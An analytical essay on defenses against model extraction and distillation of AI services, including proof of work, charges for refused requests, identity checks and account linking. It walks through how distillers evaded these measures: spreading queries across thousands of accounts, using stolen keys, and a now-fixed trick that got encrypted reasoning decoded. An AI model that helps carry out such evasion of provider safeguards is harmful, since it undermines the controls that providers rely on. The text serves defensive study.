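Puzzles take less time to solve on better hardware. If a graphics card computes a billion hashes a second, the puzzle that took the slower machine 18 minutes takes the card about a second. The provider can't make the puzzles much harder to compensate, because customers with old laptops have to solve them too.

Attackers can also divide the work among machines. Each HashCash try is independent of the others, so any number of processors can search at the same time, although Dziedzic and colleagues call HashCash difficult to parallelize. They also say, citing Back, that a puzzle only one processor could work on would give little extra protection, because an attacker could assign different puzzles to different machines. With 24 machines, the 24-hour attack on CIFAR-10 would take about an hour.

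Spam researchers tried to narrow the gap in solving time between fast and slow computers with puzzles that depend on the speed of memory, which varies less than the speed of processors. The puzzle in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* took only about four times as long on a 233 MHz set-top box as on a 3.06 GHz workstation, whose clock runs 13 times as fast. Such puzzles would be fairer to customers with slow computers, but they wouldn't stop an attacker from buying more machines.

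### Waiting and storing instead of computing

Proof of work deliberately wastes electricity. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that the waste is small, because honest customers get easy puzzles and attackers already use a lot of power to train their copies. They still suggest an alternative, proof of elapsed time, in which the user's processor is reserved for a set period without doing any work. Special secure instructions in the processor certify that the time has passed. Users without such a processor could rent one from a cloud provider.

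A service can make users wait without special hardware by delaying its answers. But an attacker can wait for a thousand answers at once on one computer, using a thousand accounts if necessary. Waiting burdens an attacker only if each wait occupies a processor, and the secure hardware is used to prove that it does.

*Proof of Spacetime as a Defensive Technique Against Model Extraction Attacks* (Fukuda, 2023) requires users to occupy storage instead. The user first generates a large set of hash values, which takes real computation, and keeps it for a set time. To prove possession, the user hashes the values together in pairs and repeats this with the results until one value is left, which takes little power. The server rebuilds the final value from the data the user sends and checks that it matches. The amount of storage is fixed, but suspicious users have to keep their data for longer, with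 suspicion again depending on the gap in privacy cost.

Fukuda tested both defenses on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 5,000 queries per user, and measured the electricity that the user's whole computer drew.

| User | Proof of work: hours | Electricity | Proof of spacetime: hours | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 13.3 | 2.40 kWh | 8.5 | 1.75 kWh |
| Knockoff Nets | 83.2 | 9.36 kWh | 100.3 | 8.44 kWh |
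| CopyCat | 103.9 | 11.52 kWh | 99.6 | 8.13 kWh |

Proof of spacetime used less electricity than proof of work for all three users. It also separated attackers from the honest customer better, because attackers took about 12 times as long as the customer, compared with six to eight times under proof of work.

Proof of work did much worse in this later test than in the original one. The honest customer waited almost 10 seconds per answer, compared with about 0.02 seconds in the 2022 experiment. Fukuda reports no times for an undefended service, so it isn't clear how much of the delay came from the puzzles. But few customers would wait 13 hours for answers on 5,000 small photographs, and the attackers' disadvantage was far smaller than the factor of 160 that Dziedzic and colleagues measured on the same task. The difference suggests that the results depend heavily on how the provider sets the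 puzzles' difficulty.

Fukuda's figures also show that a puzzle costs an attacker little money. At the paper's assumed price of 31 yen per kilowatt-hour, the Knockoff Nets attacker spent 290 yen, or roughly two dollars, on electricity, and more than half of that was for power the computer would have drawn while idle. The paper's rate for storage is even lower, about 0.02 yen per gigabyte per day. At that price, the storage requirement is unlikely to discourage attackers from running many accounts in parallel, although Fukuda argues that it does.

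Both experiments protected image classifiers. The method would be hard to transfer to large language models, because training even 50 teachers would be very expensive and the teachers would have no short list of classes to vote on. A company that distills a language model also needs a lot of computing power to train the student, so a few extra days of hashing would hardly matter.

### Ordinary prices

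Most commercial services already charge users for answers. If a classifier costs a tenth of a cent per image, 5,000 queries cost five dollars, more than twice the cost of the electricity that proof of work used in Fukuda's test. The fee also goes to the provider, whereas a solved puzzle benefits nobody.

A flat price makes extraction more expensive, but it raises everyone's costs equally, so it doesn't quite fit the definition of a proactive defense, which should burden extractors most. In a plain-language account of proof of work, Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot mention a version that fits better, in which queries with a higher privacy cost are priced higher. This would remove the advantage of fast hardware and waste no electricity. But it would share the puzzles' weakness, because a competitor with in-domain images would pay the ordinary price. A customer with unusual images might also object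 more to a higher bill than to a short delay, especially if the provider couldn't explain the charge without revealing how the defense works.

Charging users can also give a provider a reason not to stop distillers, because they are paying customers. According to Xu, Anthropic acknowledges that doing nothing about them is the easier choice commercially.

### Charges for blocked requests

Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model has written anything. According to *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic page for developers, the customer pays when the reason is biological harm, help with building a competing AI model, or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Refusals over cyberattacks and more general harms are free at that stage. Anthropic charges in the categories where it measures few false positives, and says the aim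 is to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale.

The charge works much like a calibrated puzzle. If a classifier blocks a share $b$ of someone's requests, that person pays for

$$\frac{b}{1-b}$$

refusals for every answer received. An attacker with 90% of requests blocked pays for nine refusals per answer, and one with 99% blocked pays for 99. An honest customer with a false-positive rate of 0.1% pays for about one refusal per thousand answers. Better detection therefore raises the attacker's price steeply and lowers the honest customer's.

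Each refusal is cheap because it contains no output and the customer pays only for the input. The sample refusal in the documentation has 412 input tokens. Ninety-nine of those would use about 41,000 tokens, which a well-funded company could easily afford, although attempts to extract reasoning from a long conversation would cost more. The charge probably matters most to attackers who send thousands of variations to find one that gets through. If refusals were free, only usage limits would constrain these attackers, since refusals count toward those limits too.

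The charge fits the definition of a proactive defense used here, because it leaves every answer intact and falls mainly on extractors. The detector that decides who pays fits less well, because customers it wrongly flags are billed and get no answer. Anthropic says ordinary machine-learning work can trigger the category for competing models, so someone doing that work may have the same kind of request fail repeatedly. A puzzle avoids this problem, because everyone who solves it gets the answer.

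The drop in harvested data that Anthropic reports covers all its new methods together, so it doesn't show how much the charges contributed.

### Identity checks and rules for new accounts

An identity check also requires work from customers, but once per account instead of once per query. It takes an honest company a few minutes. An attacker who relies on many false accounts has to pass the check for each one, with a new false identity.

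After finding three distillation campaigns by Chinese AI companies, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes attackers had used most. The campaigns had collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An extra setup cost of $10 per account would have added about $240,000, or 1.5 cents per exchange. That is much more than two dollars of electricity, but still small for a company training a competitive model. Stricter checks would raise the cost, but would also turn away some students and small startups who can't easily prove who they are.

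The age of an account can serve a similar purpose. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the company's rule against editing the conversation around a model's hidden reasoning. On several models, the rule applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because abuse was most concentrated among new accounts. An attacker who loses an older account to a ban therefore can't replace it with an equally useful one. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, however, the rule applies to all accounts, including older ones held by honest customers.

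A program that edits earlier messages gets an error unless its developer chooses to discard the affected reasoning. If the developer does, the model answers without that reasoning, as under OpenAI's context check, so for these developers the rule is closer to an active defense than a proactive one.

A related rule makes stolen material harder to reuse. The newest models can reread encrypted reasoning only for the account that created it or a linked account. Banned distillers therefore can't continue harvested conversations from a new account. The rule affects honest users mainly when they switch accounts mid-session, because the next response is slower and uses more tokens.

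All of these defenses work only if attackers have no easier target. Someone who finds that Claude takes too much work to distill can turn to another strong model with weaker protection. Xu reports that Anthropic published its methods partly to persuade other developers and resellers to adopt their own defenses.

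## What defenses remember about users, and attackers with many accounts

Bans, usage limits and identity checks apply to accounts, and an attacker can open more accounts. Stateful defenses have the same weakness because they treat each account as a separate user. The effect depends on what each defense stores and how many queries it needs before it acts.

### What each defense stores

The sizes in this table are for an account that has sent 10,000 color images the size of those in CIFAR-10, about 3 KB each.

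| Defense | What the provider stores | For whom | How it grows | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Past queries, except near-duplicates, and their distances | Each account | With every new kind of query | Up to 31 MB |
| VarDetect | The last 100 queries, as codes of 32 numbers | Each account | Stops at 100 queries | 13 KB |
| Proof of work | Total privacy cost | Each account | Doesn't grow | A few bytes |
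| DAWN | Queries that got a wrong label | Each account | By 3 to 43 images per 10,000 queries | 9–132 KB |
| B4B | Which of 4,096 buckets the outputs have filled | Each account | Doesn't grow | 512 bytes |
| Prediction poisoning | Nothing | – | – | None |

The figures for PRADA and DAWN would grow in proportion to image size. For a million accounts like this one, PRADA would need up to 31 terabytes and B4B about half a gigabyte. Proof of work also requires the provider to count each user's queries, to work out what an honest user's total would be after that many queries.

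Long records also slow the service down. PRADA compares each new query with every stored query of the same class, so the work per query grows with the account's history. A running total takes one lookup, however long the history. But a large service answers one customer's requests on many machines, and all of them need the current total. If updates lag, an attacker can send thousands of queries at once before the total includes them.

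The privacy risk depends on what someone could learn from a leaked record. If a hospital were the customer, PRADA's record would contain its actual scans. VarDetect stores codes, but its autoencoder is trained to reconstruct images from them, so anyone who also had the autoencoder could recover rough versions. B4B's buckets reveal only roughly what kinds of image a customer sends, and a total privacy cost reveals even less. Even the smallest record must be linked to a user, though, and Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that their defense requires the provider to identify its users.

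### Splitting the queries

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many separate users. If an alarm needs $T$ queries from one account, an attacker with $N$ queries can avoid it by spreading them across slightly more than $N/T$ accounts. For 16 million queries, that means about 1,600 accounts if the alarm needs 10,000 queries, and about 160,000 if it needs 100.

The example is close to the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic reported in February 2026, which involved 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) and 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese developers. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so an alarm set to trigger at 10,000 exchanges per account would never go off if the traffic were spread evenly.

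Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. OpenAI also reported a campaign that month, and Johnson (2026) gives the figures in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The averages in the table are approximate because most of the counts are approximate.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
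|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Up to February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | One day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| Extraction of OpenAI's reasoning | July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

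VarDetect needs 100 queries, so an average of 670 per account would be enough if it worked on text. Four would be far too few for any test of how an account's queries are distributed. OpenAI is unsure whether all of that activity was related, so the real attackers may have sent more than four prompts each, but the number was clearly small.

The content of their prompts exposed these accounts. The attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI has since fixed the bug that allowed this, so the method no longer works, however many accounts an attacker has. Zhipu also tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable. According to Anthropic, the model's safeguards in that field frustrated the attempt, and Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because they considered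 those less protected.

Some distillers don't need to write their own queries. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training. Because real people wrote these requests, a detector that looks for unusual queries would find little. Anthropic also received confidential material, including working passwords and internal company code, from people who thought they were using a different model. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps.

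### Doubts about the campaigns

Most of this evidence comes from companies accusing their competitors, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, which it bases on network addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. OpenAI blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a core part of the July campaign. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this and declined to tell him more "for security reasons". He had asked Moonshot for comment when his article appeared.

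DeepSeek first faced such allegations in early 2025, after releasing its R1 model. According to Javaheri and colleagues, the published R1 paper and a news article in *Nature* later rebutted them. Both date from 2025, so they don't address the accusations about Claude.

Even if the attributions are right, the exchanges may have helped the accused companies less than their number suggests. Interconnects, reacting to the February figures, considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. It estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, which could noticeably improve a model. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open language model, used about 20 billion tokens for a similar stage of training. But Interconnects doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' success, because a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse and reinforcement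 learning requires a model to generate its own attempts.

The September figures weaken part of this argument. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days, about 80 times the February total, and 151 million by Alibaba between May and July. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Interconnects assumed, they would total at least 1.5 trillion tokens. But the argument's point about reinforcement learning still stands, and the volume of data doesn't show how much the data improved a model.

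US security agencies take a much stronger view, describing distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. The think tank CNAS (2026) worries that each round of distillation gives Chinese developers lasting gains just as AI may begin to speed up its own development.

### Charging for each query

Dziedzic and colleagues offer two replies to attackers with many accounts. One is that the attacker still has to solve puzzles on every account. These puzzles, however, become hard only on accounts with a long history. If the Knockoff Nets attacker on CIFAR-10 had divided its 9,000 queries among 90 accounts, its privacy cost would have exceeded an honest customer's by about 49 on each account, instead of by 4,437 on one. By the paper's formula, the hardest puzzle would then have taken about 1.4 times as long as the easiest.

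Their other reply is the untested version of proof of work that prices each query separately. If a query with privacy cost $c_i$ takes $h(c_i)$ seconds of work, the attacker's total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(c_i),$$

which is the same however many accounts send the queries. This solves the Sybil problem, but the figures that Dziedzic and colleagues report suggest that it would be much worse at separating attackers from customers. The average Knockoff Nets query had about twice the privacy cost of an honest one on digits and house numbers, and only 1.2 times the cost on CIFAR-10.

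Making the work increase more steeply with privacy cost could widen that difference. To make the average attacker's query on CIFAR-10 take 100 times as long as the average honest one, the work would have to increase about 11,000-fold for each additional unit of privacy cost. An honest customer's image one unit above average would then take about 11,000 times as long as an average one. A running total evens out these differences over thousands of queries, so a provider without one has to accept either attacks that take little work or very long waits for some honest customers.

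Charging for each query also deters attackers only if they pay their own bills. Anthropic reports that resellers use stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, the credentials programs use to access the service. With a stolen key, an honest company gets the bill, and checking its identity wouldn't reveal the attacker. Computational puzzles have an advantage here because someone still has to solve them.

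### Scrambling each account's outputs

An account that sends 670 images can fill at most 16% of B4B's buckets, and at that level B4B adds negligible noise. Its protection against an attacker with thousands of accounts therefore depends on scrambling each account's outputs differently, so that a copy trained on outputs from several accounts would get inconsistent answers.

To combine the outputs from two accounts, the attacker has to submit the same images through both and work out how the outputs correspond. If the transformation only changes the order of the numbers, one image may be enough, because the attacker can match equal values. If every new number is a different weighted sum of all 2,048 original ones, an exact match takes about 2,048 shared images, more than three times what an account with 670 queries can send. Outputs for real images probably vary in fewer independent ways, so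 an attacker might get a good approximation with fewer images.

Honest customers lose little, because they train their own classifiers on the outputs and the order of the numbers doesn't matter for that. But a company with several accounts would have to keep each account's outputs separate. The method also has no obvious equivalent for classifiers or language models, because scrambling the label "cat" or a paragraph of text would make the answer unusable to the customer.

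### Linking accounts

A provider can also look for signs that many accounts belong to the same attacker, then add up their queries. In the February campaigns, 15 average accounts together would have reached 10,000 exchanges. It would take 2,500 of the accounts that sent OpenAI four prompts each to reach the same total.

Some attackers have made linking their accounts fairly easy. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in identical, synchronized patterns, and that the metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

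Other attackers were more careful. The September report describes a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and traffic routed through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linked accounts may only share a reseller. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization so it can act against them together. It can also require identity verification for accounts that show signs of resale.

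Companies can also compare what they find. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies and cloud providers, and the White House plans to pass on information about foreign campaigns, according to ASIS International. The government's plan is unlikely to frighten Chinese developers, according to Lawfare.

Linking accounts makes mistakes more harmful, because one wrong flag can affect every connected account. People in the same office may share a network address, and a family may share a payment card. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI bans thousands or even tens of thousands of coordinated accounts in a week and removes whole networks at once.

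In early November, OpenAI also began limiting how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). A few days later, many users complained that they had lost their accounts. Many of these accounts had been shared or resold, but some users said nobody else had used theirs. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that subscribers paying $200 a month were among those affected, and that some users got no warning. The connection to distillation is speculation, as 机器之心 stresses, and the complaints don't show how many bans were mistaken. But a mistaken ban can harm a customer much more than a few wrong answers, because unfinished work may disappear with the account. In an earlier case, OpenAI took 11 days to restore a security researcher's account and apologize.

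### Judging requests in batches

Linking accounts fails if they have nothing visible in common. Javaheri and colleagues therefore recommend work on batch-level defenses, which would judge a set of related requests together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but not when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

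Javaheri and colleagues haven't built such a defense, but a simple version might convert each request into a list of numbers that represents its content, group similar requests from all accounts, and flag groups that grow unusually fast. Opening more accounts wouldn't make a group smaller. The same method might catch attackers while they are still experimenting. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its reasoning, and then used the successful ones in a larger attack. Javaheri and colleagues expect batch-level defenses to help with other problems too, such as using a model to grade a rival's answers or automatically searching for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards.

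False alarms would be a serious problem, because a popular app that puts the same instructions before every customer's question also produces thousands of similar requests for one narrow task. Attackers could reword their prompts to avoid being grouped, and the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded would already be as varied as ordinary traffic. The defense would also be stateful in an unusual way. The provider would have to keep some record of everyone's recent requests, and how it treated one customer could depend on what strangers had sent.

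The speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy. Javaheri and colleagues think that existing batch-level defenses probably recognize attacks only in hindsight, and that real-time detection is difficult when attackers have accounts in many places. At Alibaba's peak, a detector one day late would have missed nearly 3 million exchanges. By the lower of Interconnects' estimates of exchange length, that is about 30 billion tokens, 1.5 times as many as Olmo 3's developers used.
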